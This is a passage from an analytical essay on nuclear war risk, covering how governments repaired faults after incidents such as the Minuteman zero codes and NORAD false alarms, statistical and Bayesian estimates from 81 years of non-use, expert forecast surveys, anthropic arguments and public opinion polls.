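The Minuteman missiles show how large that difference could be. Until 1977, according to Blair (2015), the panel that unlocked them was set to eight zeros, which every launch crew knew. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair, who served in a launch crew in the 1970s, quotes a 1973 technical manual, under which the switches "will be set at 00000000" in normal conditions. The March 1978 checklist has a new step for entering an unlock code, which the crew would receive with the launch order.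 Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair's story confuses the coded locks of Kennedy's order with "use control systems". The objection affects the history of the locks, but not Blair's main point that the crews needed no code from outside.

The 1977 change came about because the Air Force wanted to save money by employing fewer missile crews. To make up for more frequent shifts, it decided to let one crew member sleep on duty, which weakened a rule that two people must always watch each other around nuclear weapons. According to an official history of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles and bombers, the new panels were meant "to prevent unauthorized launch" while one of the two slept. By that account, a safeguard people had wanted since the late 1950s was added to these missiles as part of a cost-cutting measure.

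The history of locks therefore partly supports both theories. Scientists, members of Congress and the White House foresaw a danger and acted before a disaster, which is a success by the standards of high-reliability theory. But the pressure came largely from outside the armed forces, and the missile force changed when it had its own reason to, which is broadly consistent with Sagan's point about organisational interests.

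### Bomber crashes and safer warheads

From the start of the 1960s, the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept some bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs at all times, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On 24 January 1961, a SAC B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. One of them went through most of the steps needed to explode. In 1969, a safety engineer at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe in the United States.

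In January 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker near Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. Two years later a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and the explosives in all four of its bombs detonated. SAC stopped carrying nuclear weapons on airborne alert almost immediately.

That speed is misleading, because McNamara had already proposed ending the flights in 1966. They were expensive, and long-range missiles could now do much of their job. New radars would also warn of an attack in time for bombers on the ground to take off. The military chiefs objected, and the two sides compromised on fewer flights. Palomares strengthened McNamara's case and Thule settled it, but both crashes came after the flights had lost much of their military purpose. The flights had continued after Goldsboro, the crash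 that came closest to a nuclear explosion.

The Thule aircraft was also there as a safety measure. Its crew had been circling to check that the base's early-warning radar was still standing, in case an attack silenced it. If the bomber had crashed into the radar and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost both the radar and the crew watching it, and detected a nuclear explosion. This is one of the best examples in normal-accident theory of a safeguard creating a new way to fail.

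Making the warheads safer took much longer. Engineers developed electrical systems that keep stray current from setting off a bomb in a crash or fire, and conventional explosives that are very hard to detonate by accident. The first bomb with the modern electrical system entered service in 1977. Sandia had been urging the government since 1974 to modify or retire older weapons, but some of them stayed on bombers parked on alert until 1990, when the defence secretary removed one type because of the danger from fire. The safer explosives are heavier for the same power, so the Navy chose ordinary explosives for its Trident missile warheads to let the missiles fly farther, and it still uses them.

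Careless handling of nuclear weapons continued after the Cold War. In August 2007 a B-52 flew across the United States carrying six nuclear-armed cruise missiles, apparently without its crew knowing. The Air Force's two top leaders lost their jobs the following June, and by 2009 the service had put its nuclear bombers and missiles under a new command. The response was fairly quick, but nobody had noticed the missing weapons for more than a day, even though the military had had six decades to improve how it tracked them.

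### Repairing the warning system

The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 led to the fastest repairs. After simulated attack data got into its live computers in November 1979, NORAD built a separate centre for testing software, which began work on 29 September 1980. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) found in their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, that officials took less than two months to rush through a set of approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months.

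NORAD also needed the new $16 million centre to finish a computer upgrade it had begun planning in the 1960s, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report on the failures by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO). The false warning probably explains the speed of the decision better than the decision itself.

In June 1980, a faulty chip at NORAD turned a routine check into a report of an attack. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to confirm that the lines were working, and these had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. NORAD had no display of what it was sending. Three days later, with the separate test centre still almost four months from opening, engineers tried to find the fault by running the live system in the same way. This set off a second alarm, and bomber crews started their engines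 again.

By October NORAD had changed the format of the check message, added software to trace each warning through the system, and installed a display of outgoing messages. At least four organisations had examined the chip or its circuit board and concluded that tarnish had not caused the failure. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors.

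This is close to what high-reliability theory predicts, although learning had started late. NORAD's spokesmen thought its equipment might produce two or three false messages a year, but nobody had kept a record of them before June 1980. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether officers busy tracing false data could have recognised a real attack if one had followed. The repairs did not resolve that question.

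Problems that had not caused a public alarm went unfixed for much longer. In 1978, GAO recommended that NORAD replace its computers, which were too weak for the job but which the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made it use. GAO also called for a power supply that would keep working when the commercial supply failed. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985), the head of GAO, told Congress that the power supply was due that November, seven years after GAO recommended it. The Defense Department had promised new computers by 1987 but now expected them in 1992 at the earliest. Bowsher added that NORAD had dealt with the causes of the earlier failures but that "false events have not stopped".

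These delays may partly reflect the difficulty of the work, since replacing a whole computer system is much harder than changing a message format. GAO also blamed a good part of the trouble on management divided among several organisations. But public embarrassment seems to have affected the pace too, since the test centre got its approvals in a fraction of the usual time. In 1982 a congressional committee asked for quarterly progress reports, which might have kept up the pressure. The Defense Department answered that this was "a little much for us to do", and Bowsher found no sign that it had sent any.

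### Launch notices and a centre that never opened

On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands during training. One appeared as if it might reach the United States, and American commanders held a conference to assess the threat. GAO saw no complete technical fix, because no warning system can allow for every exception. Advance notice is a better remedy, since an officer who expects a launch is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

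The superpowers had agreed in 1971 to give notice of certain launches. In September 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, permanent offices in Washington and Moscow for exchanging such notices. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had campaigned for the centres since the early 1980s, largely because they feared that an accident or another country's attack could draw the superpowers into war. In May 1988 the superpowers promised at least 24 hours' notice of every test of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The March 1980 launch shows why such notice was useful, but it is hard to call an agreement made eight years later a response to it. The 1987 and 1988 agreements came as relations improved under Reagan and Gorbachev.

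The launch-notification system has lasted. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of launches under the 1988 agreement. But that agreement covers only American and Russian missiles, so it did not apply to the research rocket that Norway launched in 1995. Norway had given notice of that launch, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews.

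A joint warning centre could have helped with this kind of mistake. American and Russian officers would have sat in the same building in Moscow, seen data from both countries' warning systems and asked each other about anything strange. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to the centre in principle in 1998, and Clinton and Putin signed a detailed agreement in June 2000. The two countries had already tried a temporary version at a base in Colorado, where Russian and American officers worked side by side over the New Year of 2000 in case the date change caused computer faults.

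The permanent centre was supposed to open within about a year. Negotiators could not agree on taxes or on who would pay for any accident during construction, and then relations worsened over American missile defences. Neither theory of organisations explains this failure very well, because both governments had identified the problem, designed a remedy and tested it. But they never gave the centre enough priority to overcome minor legal disputes while relations were still fairly good.

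### Blame and secrecy

India dismissed three air force officers within six months of accidentally firing a missile into Pakistan in 2022. Its defence minister also told parliament that the government was reviewing its procedures for operating, maintaining and inspecting such missiles. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation but did not get one. The dismissals did not address a gap in a 2005 agreement between the two countries, which requires them to notify each other of ballistic missile tests but does not cover cruise missiles, such as the one India fired.

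Sagan would expect this emphasis on individuals. If three people broke the rules, the organisation can close the matter without asking why a maintenance error could launch a missile. India may also have changed its equipment or procedures, but neither Pakistan, which has the most reason to want to know, nor any other outsider can check.

Secrecy also makes the American record harder to judge. Bruce Blair wrote a study of launch-on-warning and the weaknesses of nuclear command for a congressional research office, and the Pentagon classified it so highly that the National Security Archive (2019) has been unable to find a copy. Blair also cites a list, released under freedom of information law, of nearly 1,500 minor incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013, including broken equipment, security lapses and deliberate violations of safety rules. The high number could reflect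 poor safety, but it could also mean that people were reporting small problems, as high-reliability theorists recommend.

Bennett notes that the shared study of incidents has made anaesthesia and air travel safer, but nuclear forces cannot easily copy this practice. An American commander can learn from an American accident, but a Russian, Indian or Pakistani officer with the same kind of equipment may never hear of it.

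### High alert and the case for it

The NORAD repairs made false warnings less likely, but the danger also depends on how a government plans to respond to one. Suppose a convincing false alarm happens once in ten years, and each time there is a one in 100 chance that a president would respond by launching missiles. The risk of a mistaken launch is then one in 1,000 a year. Equipment that prevented four out of five such alarms would cut it to one in 5,000. A firm policy of waiting for nuclear explosions before launching would remove nearly all of the remaining risk from false alarms, however many there were.

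American officials understood this problem before they had the means to launch on warning. Around 1960, planners at the National Security Council pointed out that a president could recall bombers but not missiles, and thought it essential not to launch missiles on a false warning. According to a witness, McNamara once told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defence secretary and Kennedy was president, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure enough survived.

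By the late 1970s, American policy had shifted toward launching on warning. Warning satellites had made a quick launch more practical, and the Carter administration added a "launch under attack" option to the nuclear war plan. In the autumn of 1979 William Odom, the White House aide who dealt with that year's false alarms, advised dropping the option. He argued that the warning systems were "just not good enough", that the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, and that their explosions could destroy American missiles arriving later. His superiors ignored the advice. Two years later, after chip failures had caused more false alarms, President Reagan issued a directive under which the United States would not rely irrevocably on launching on warning, but would leave Soviet planners uncertain about whether it might.

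There is a serious military case for keeping missiles on high alert. Harold Brown, later Carter's defence secretary, argued in 1970 that the possibility of a quick launch would make an attack on the Minuteman silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" idea. An attacker that expects to hit empty silos has less reason to attack. Defenders of high alert add that if both countries took their missiles off alert, the first to put them back in a crisis might seem to be preparing an attack, and the other could feel it had to strike first. Keeping the missiles ready also does not oblige a president to fire them. Hart and Goldwater defended the June 1980 bomber alerts on similar grounds, arguing that crews had only a few minutes to escape an attack and that starting their engines did not send them to war.

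The argument is strongest for bombers, because they can take off and come back. For missiles, it depends on how much time a president has. A 1975 RAND report estimated that it would take about seven minutes from a president's decision for the missiles to reach high altitude. The first missile-detecting radars gave 15 minutes of warning, which left about eight minutes to check the data, consult, decide and send the order. Satellites can detect a launch earlier, about half an hour before a long-range missile lands, but a missile from a nearby submarine could arrive much sooner. A critic inside the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide in a few minutes but thought that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

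The American president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack is harder to classify as an unrepaired fault, because it began as a safeguard. After Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express permission, which took the decision away from the generals. Coded locks later helped enforce presidential control. But no one else has to agree with the president's decision, so these protections do not help if the president is mistaken or unstable.

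Defenders of the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike say that requiring a second person's consent could delay retaliation until it was no longer possible, and that an enemy might attack in the hope that the two would disagree. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate hearing in November 2017 that officers would refuse an illegal order, and warned that changes could weaken deterrence. The argument about delay is reasonable when warheads are already on their way, but much weaker when the United States would be using nuclear weapons first, since a president planning that would usually have time to consult someone. Chatham House recommends involving more people in decisions during a crisis and giving them more time.

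Governments broadly fixed technical faults more readily than dangerous policies, but they were slow to replace warheads and computers. How much a fix would weaken the mission or strain the budget is a better predictor of the delay. A new message format cost almost nothing. Locks on the weapons in Europe left them about as ready as before, the Minuteman codes helped to save money, and airborne alert ended once missiles had made it less necessary. Safer explosives would have shortened the range of a missile, so the Navy went without them. High alert partly fits the pattern too, because President George H.W. Bush took the bombers and the older Minuteman missiles off alert in September 1991, when the Soviet threat was fading.

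The Minuteman missiles that remained on alert are the hardest case for this explanation. George W. Bush said as a candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert could create "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch", and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither changed the posture as president. Submarines at sea can retaliate after the silos are gone, so the reasoning that ended airborne alert should also have weakened the case for keeping the silo missiles ready to fire. Planners may doubt that submarines alone would be enough, or that orders would reach them. The National Security Archive suggests a simpler reason, that the two presidents may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

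## Probability: what 81 years without nuclear war can show

Eighty-one years have passed without nuclear war since August 1945. If the chance of war had been 1% in each of those years, the chance of avoiding it throughout would have been 44%. At 2% a year, it would have been 19%. The danger could therefore have been serious all along without making this outcome extremely unlikely.

A common statistical test rejects any hypothesis under which the observed result had less than a 1 in 20 chance of occurring. By this test, 81 years without nuclear war rule out a constant risk above about 3.6% a year, which would mean a nuclear war about every 28 years on average. They are compatible with any lower risk, including zero.

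### How much the quiet years should change a mind

Still, 81 years without nuclear war are more likely if the annual risk is low than if it is high. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, gives the size of the revision. Someone might have thought in 1945 that the annual risk was equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 92% at the lower figure and 19% at the higher one. The probability that the lower figure is right therefore rises from 50% to 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.19), or about 83%. This person's estimate of the risk in the coming year falls from just over 1% to about 0.4%.

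The starting belief matters, though. Someone who was 90% sure of the higher figure in 1945 would still be 66% sure of it now. The record also barely helps to distinguish between small risks. Someone who began with even odds between 0.1% and 0.01% a year would now favour the lower figure by only 52 to 48, and it would take almost 3,000 years without nuclear war to reject 0.1% by the one in 20 test. The difference is important because, if a war would kill 5 billion people, a risk of 0.1% means an average of 5 million deaths a year, while a risk of 0.01% means 500,000.

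### Risk that rises and falls

These calculations assume that every year was equally dangerous, which is certainly false. If the risk had been 30% in 1962, because of the Cuban missile crisis, and 0.1% in every other year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would have been 65%. A constant risk with the same average, about 0.47% a year, gives 68%, so the absence of war barely helps us tell the two patterns apart. But they have different implications for today. Under the first pattern, a calm year is quite safe and a serious crisis is extremely dangerous, so governments should put most of their effort into avoiding crises.

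The years were not independent tests either. Leaders who had been through the Cuban missile crisis were more careful afterwards, and the number of nuclear-armed states grew from one to nine. Some of these changes reduced the risk and others increased it, so an average over 81 years may be a poor guide to the next ten.

However, a long quiet period need not mean that anything has changed. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) used data on wars from 1823 to 2003 to simulate histories in which the chance of a large war stays constant. Most of the simulated histories included a stretch at least as peaceful as the years from 1940 to 2003, when no more than five large wars began. The same model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. The simulations weaken the argument that nuclear deterrence or wiser leaders explain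 the long peace, but they do not refute it, because they show only that a constant risk could have produced the peace, not that it did.

### Near misses as data

Near misses far outnumber nuclear wars, so they might make up for the shortage of data. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) built a framework for using near misses. They reject the simplest estimate, one nuclear war in the 72 years they considered, partly because in 1945 the United States had the only nuclear weapons and did not have to fear retaliation.

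Their model starts from two ways in which a nuclear war can begin. A government may strike first because it faces a threat, knowing that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons. Or it may wrongly believe that it is already under nuclear attack and launch what it thinks is retaliation. The yearly rate of nuclear war is then

λ = (λ_T × P_T) + (λ_F × P_F)

Here λ_T is how often serious threats arise, and P_T is the chance that one of them leads to a deliberate first strike. λ_F is how often a government falsely believes it is under nuclear attack, and P_F is the chance that it responds by launching. With invented numbers, a threat every five years and a one-in-200 chance of a first strike would contribute 0.1% a year. A false belief every 20 years and a one-in-100 chance of a launch would add 0.05%, for a total of 0.15% a year.

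Baum and colleagues divide these two branches into 14 pathways. Six begin with one of three threats: a war that a nuclear-armed state fights directly, a war it fights through others, or a crisis without war. Each can escalate on purpose or by mistake. Four begin with a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist attack, for which a government blames another state. The last four are false alarms caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as the launch of a research rocket, human error or faulty equipment.

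Baum and colleagues then sorted 60 historical incidents into the pathways. This gives a rough idea of how often each pathway begins, though the list covers wars and American incidents better than nuclear terrorism. It does not show how likely an incident is to lead to nuclear war. Because historians disagree about how close each incident came, the team decided not to calculate a total probability of nuclear war.

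A simple model treats all 60 incidents between 1945 and 2018 as near misses, each with the same chance q of causing a nuclear war. The chance that none did is (1 − q)^60, which is 94% if q is 0.1%, 55% if it is 1%, and about 5% if it is 5%. The corresponding risks of war are about 0.08%, 0.8% and 4% a year. The one in 20 test rejects any q above 4.9%, or about 4% a year. The 73 years without nuclear war would give the same annual limit if nobody had recorded any near misses. If historians found 60 more incidents, the limit on q would halve and the limit on the annual risk would stay the same.

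Counting near misses therefore adds nothing to the estimate unless someone can judge how close each came to war. One historian might give the worst incident a 20% chance of causing nuclear war, two other incidents 5% each, and the remaining 57 incidents 0.1% each. That averages 0.49% a year, and more than half of it comes from one incident. Another historian might think all of these figures are ten times too high, which would make the average 0.05%. Neither would be surprised that no nuclear war has happened. This example roughly expresses the dispute between Chatham House and Tertrais in numbers. Bennett expects case studies to be more useful for identifying dangerous pathways than for producing a precise probability.

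### Guessing the missing step

Some researchers have put numbers on single pathways. Martin Hellman's 2008 model, as Baum and colleagues describe it, covers a crisis like the one over Cuba and multiplies four quantities:

- An event that could start such a crisis happens 0.06 times a year, or about once every 17 years.
- The chance that it becomes a full crisis is one in three.
- The chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon is between 10% and 50%.
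- The chance that this use grows into full-scale war is also between 10% and 50%.

The result is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. The first two figures are based on only three historical events, one of which was the Cuban crisis itself. The last two are guesses, and they account for the entire 25-fold range.

In 2013, Barrett and colleagues modelled false alarms in a similar way, following the American chain of command. An alarm automatically sets off a conference of officers, who may pass it to a second conference that assesses the threat. The second may pass it to a third, which briefs the president, who may order a launch. There are records of how often alarms reached the earlier stages, but no president has ever ordered a launch, so nobody can observe how often the last step happens.

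The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes an attempt to get such numbers from experts. In three workshops in 2024, 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists and other experts considered imaginary crises in which 25 people had already died. Each crisis was between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. The participants estimated the chance of moving up each step of an escalation ladder: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in its region, American nuclear use, and finally a nuclear attack on a US state. They could also estimate the chance of skipping steps.

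The experts disagreed so much that, in one scenario involving China, their highest and lowest estimates for reaching the top of the escalation ladder differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, one expert's figures implied a nuclear attack on a US state after about 11 seconds, and another's a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. The experts' fields made no difference to how likely they thought escalation was.

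Part of this spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of five steps. If each step has a 10% chance, the chance of completing all five is one in 100,000, and if each has a 1% chance, it is one in 10 billion. The Carnegie Endowment also accepts that the smallest estimates probably all mean "practically impossible". But a tenfold disagreement about a single step is still large. The experts also disagreed about the route, naming at least five different paths as the most likely in each scenario.

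### Asking for the total

Forecasters can also estimate the overall probability of nuclear war directly rather than step by step. Scouras warns that such estimates rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. Katzenstein distinguishes risk, which people can calculate, from uncertainty, which they cannot, and thinks scholars have too often treated nuclear war as a risk in this sense.

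One reason to use numbers anyway is that words are easier to misread. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at 30%, but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were favourable. The story comes from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey so far of nuclear experts' estimates of the risk.

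The survey asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. Its participants were 110 people with experience in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. They answered two questionnaires between March and August 2024, typically spending nine hours and writing about 4,200 words of explanation.

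The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Half of the experts gave answers between 1% and 18.5%, and half of the superforecasters between 0.15% and 2.3%. A separate sample of 401 members of the public had a median of 10%. People with high estimates pointed to tensions between nuclear powers, new weapons and the weakening of arms control. Those with low estimates stressed how long it has been since nuclear weapons were last used, and some doubted that a nuclear war would kill as many as 10 million people.

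The table compares these results with earlier surveys that Williams and colleagues collected, with Hellman's model, and with a figure from the forecaster Nate Silver that Katzenstein considers reasonable. The last column shows how likely 81 years without nuclear war would have been if the annual probability had applied since 1945.

| Estimate | Forecast | Per year | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
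| Nuclear experts, 1997 | 29% for use in combat by 2047 | 0.68% | 58% |
| Security experts, 2005 | 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years | 2.2% | 16% |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a crisis | 0.02–0.5% | 67–98% |
| Nuclear experts, 2022 | 8% for a war that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 0.11% | 91% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 4% for the same event | 0.05% | 96% |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | 5% for 10 million deaths by 2045 | 0.24% | 82% |
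| Superforecasters, 2024 | 1% for the same event | 0.05% | 96% |
| US public, 2024 | 10% for the same event | 0.5% | 67% |
| Silver | Large-scale nuclear war | 0.35% | 75% |

The rows describe different events, so they are only roughly comparable. The years without a nuclear attack do not rule out any of these estimates. Even the highest, a 2005 estimate of a 20% chance of an attack within ten years, passes the one in 20 test. No attack came in those ten years, but if the estimate was right, there was an 80% chance of that.

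The superforecasters' lower figure deserves modest extra weight because of their record. Most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions that resolved within six months, and nobody has a record of forecasting nuclear wars. The experts have relevant knowledge, but most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and people who think nuclear war is likely may be more inclined to work on preventing it.

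Forecasts over shorter periods are easier to check. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collected several from autumn 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave that a 16% chance within a year. Six weeks later, Good Judgment, another forecasting organisation, gave it 5%. The prediction market Hypermind put the chance of a hostile nuclear explosion within two months at 11%, which would be about 50% over a year if the risk stayed the same. The physicist Max Tegmark gave a 17% chance of imminent global nuclear war. None of these events happened, which is weak evidence against the higher figures.

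Governments act on such estimates. The journalist Bob Woodward, cited by the Carnegie Endowment, reports that American intelligence estimated a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. The estimate reportedly led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. The Russian troops withdrew without being surrounded, so nobody can tell whether the estimate was accurate.

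Williams and colleagues asked experts about six policies, including a secure communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and a review by each state of how its weapons might be launched by mistake. The median expert thought that all six together would halve the risk of catastrophe. But the experts saw only a 15% chance that governments would act on either of the two policies named here, their favourites, within three years. If the experts are right, states are neglecting measures within their power. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, which summarises an article based on the survey, reports that participants saw less benefit in two widely discussed ideas: promising not to use nuclear weapons first and ending the US president's sole authority to launch them.

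### Which bets count

Some early forecasters were much more confident than these experts. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1950 that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with humanity extinct, civilisation in ruins or the world under a single government. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told American scientists in 1960 that if the arms race continued, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. The race continued, but neither prediction came true. Katzenstein thinks eight decades of non-use would have astonished the experts of the late 1940s.

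In Buck Shlegeris's blog post, an imagined opponent cites Russell to claim that pessimists lost the argument. In 1945 people could have bet on how many nuclear weapons would be used in war over the next 50 years, or how many people those weapons would kill. Both numbers turned out to be zero. Shlegeris admits that a pessimist would have lost those bets, but argues that pessimists would have won most bets on how people would act, such as whether anyone would build a doomsday machine or whether governments would take particular precautions against accidental war.

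Bayes' rule lets us compare the strength of the evidence from non-use with that from reckless acts. Shlegeris suggests that a pessimist might have given non-use a 30% chance. If an optimist gave it 80%, non-use favours the optimist by a factor of 80/30, or about 2.7. Shlegeris also suggests that the pessimist would have given various reckless acts a 30% chance each, and the optimist only 5%. Each such act that happened then favours the pessimist by a factor of six, so a single one would outweigh non-use.

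This works only if someone chose the bets in advance. *The Doomsday Machine* describes the reckless things that governments did, but seldom those they could have done and didn't. Each reckless act that did not happen favours the optimist by 95/70, or about 1.4. If someone had listed ten possible acts in 1945, the results would favour the pessimist by about 25 to one if three of them had happened, but the optimist by almost three to one if only one had. A reader commenting on *How good is humanity at coordination?* objected that Shlegeris would also have lost money by betting every year against any new step to reduce the risk, since in some years states agreed arms control treaties or gave up their weapons.

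The opponent's best reply is that non-use is the only bet clearly connected to what people care about. Reckless conduct matters because it could lead to war, and if it never does, perhaps it was less dangerous than it looked. This is close to Rohin Shah's view that some unknown filter makes the worst failures unlikely. But conduct can still be informative when outcomes are rare. Fifty drunk drives without a crash show that the chance of a crash per trip is not very high, but an insurer would still want to know about the drinking because it has seen many other drunk drivers. Nobody has seen other nuclear-armed worlds, so the conduct bets are weaker evidence about nuclear risk than drinking is about a driver's risk.

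### Survivors as witnesses

Another objection is that a nuclear war that killed everyone would have left nobody to observe it, so anyone looking back at the record was bound to find that no such war had happened. In the interview *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg asks whether 70 years of nuclear peace mean that the world is safe, or only that this is one of the few lucky planets with surviving observers. The size of this selection effect depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist.

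A participant in the discussion of Shlegeris's post worked through an example. Humans are equally likely to be competent or less competent at handling dangerous technology, and each possibility gives different odds for what happens:

| | Everyone survives | 5% survive | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Less competent | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who exists. If humans are competent, 98.6% of survivors across the possible worlds live in a world where everyone survived (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05)). If humans are less competent, the share is still 90.9% (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05)), because the dead are not counted. Finding oneself in an undamaged world is therefore almost equally likely either way, and it raises the probability that humans are competent only from 50%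 to about 52%.

Under another rule, the self-indication assumption, people should also treat their own existence as evidence for whichever hypothesis has more people in it. An average of 71% of people survive under the competence hypothesis, compared with 11% under the alternative. Including this evidence raises the probability of competence to 87.5%. An ordinary update gives the same result, since an undamaged world had a 70% chance under competence and a 10% chance under the alternative.

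The self-sampling rule's answer depends on who counts as an observer. The 52% comes from counting only people alive now. About 14 people have lived and died for every person alive today, and including them raises the answer to about 87%. The participant who made up the example saw this arbitrariness as a reason to distrust any argument that relies on the rule.

Shah's reply does not depend on which rule is chosen. Disasters short of extinction leave plenty of witnesses, and no disaster caused by humans has killed even 10% of humanity. The worst, the Second World War, killed about 2%. If disasters short of extinction had been likely, survivors would be living with the results. *Nuclear war anthropics* likewise points out that a war could have destroyed most of the United States and the Soviet Union while people elsewhere survived. Selection looks so powerful in the table's example because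 the example assumes that less competent humans have a 70% chance of dying out. Its creator thought the real chance was far lower.

*Nuclear fine tuning* replies that selection also matters when a war would leave far fewer people alive, even if it didn't kill everyone. This is correct under the self-sampling rule, but the effect is modest. In a version of the example where the chance of nuclear war is 10% if humans are competent and 70% if they are not, avoiding a war that would kill a tenth of humanity raises the probability of competence from 50% to 74%. An update that ignores selection would raise it to 75%. If the war would kill 60% of humanity, about as many as in the worst estimates of its climate effects, the probability rises to 65%, so selection weakens the evidence from non-use but leaves more than half of the ordinary increase.

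Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed even for extinction. An earlier paper that Sandberg co-wrote had claimed that survivors systematically underestimate dangers that could have killed them. In its main example, each period has a 50% chance of a disaster, and life survives one disaster in ten. Surviving worlds will typically have seen a disaster in only one period in 11, so their records seem to understate the danger by a factor of 5.5.

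Thomas accepts the arithmetic but thinks it omits half of the evidence, because surviving for many periods would be very unlikely if disasters were that common. Over 20 periods, the chance of survival is about six in a million if the true rate is one in two, but 18% if it is one in 11. Survival is therefore evidence for a lower rate, and this cancels out the selection effect, which points to a higher one.

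Thomas imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth and would be alive whatever happened here. The Martian can learn from the Earth's history in the ordinary way. An Earthling can know the same facts, and Thomas sees no reason why being the Earthling should change the estimate. Others disagree about how to treat the fact of one's own existence, and Baum and colleagues count selection as a reason to think the risk is higher than the record suggests. But the correction may be small even for those who accept it. A participant in the discussion of Shlegeris's post recalled Sandberg's estimate that selection changes the risk of nuclear war by less than a factor of two, whereas the highest and lowest annual figures in the table of forecasts differ by a factor of about 100.

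## Surveys and experiments: public concern and the norm against nuclear use

Americans tend to think a catastrophic nuclear war is more likely than nuclear experts do, but few rank it among their country's main problems. Polls since at least the 1980s have found that people fear nuclear war but give it low priority. A government has little reason to make costly changes to reduce a danger that voters rarely raise, even if they believe it is real.

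### Fear without priority

Rendall collects much of the polling in the 2022 article on nuclear war as a predictable surprise. In the 1980s, large minorities of Americans thought nuclear war likely within ten years, and most expected to die if it came. The psychologist Susan Fiske combined the two estimates in 1987 and found that people were in effect giving themselves a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. For example, someone who put the chance of war at 40% and the chance of dying in it at 80% would imply a 32% chance. But few Americans called nuclear war one of the country's most important problems, except for a few years in the middle of the decade.

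Two researchers at the University of New Hampshire found the same thing among their students. About 44% thought there was at least an even chance of nuclear war before 2000, and 88% did not expect, or did not want, to survive one. More than half were involved in some social or political cause, but only 12% were involved in anything directly related to the arms race.

In two online surveys in 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to 50%. Rendall thinks these answers partly reflect fear of terrorism. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, there was much public discussion of nuclear war, but by mid-year Americans named inflation as the country's top problem by a wide margin.

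Russian polls look similar. In 2015, 2016 and 2018, between 75% and 80% of respondents said that a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would lead to human extinction. In 2019, over half expressed some concern about nuclear war. An analysis of Russian social media in 2022 found that people feared escalation in Ukraine but worried most about inflation and empty shelves.

These numbers may overstate the fear, because being asked about nuclear war can itself make people anxious. In one European survey, 39% agreed at least partly that they had never seriously worried about nuclear war, while 80% agreed at least partly that the prospect frightened them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed at least partly with both statements. Asking people to name the most important problem is also a crude measure of concern, since a voter who names inflation may still want the government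 to work on nuclear risk.

### Why fear rarely becomes a demand

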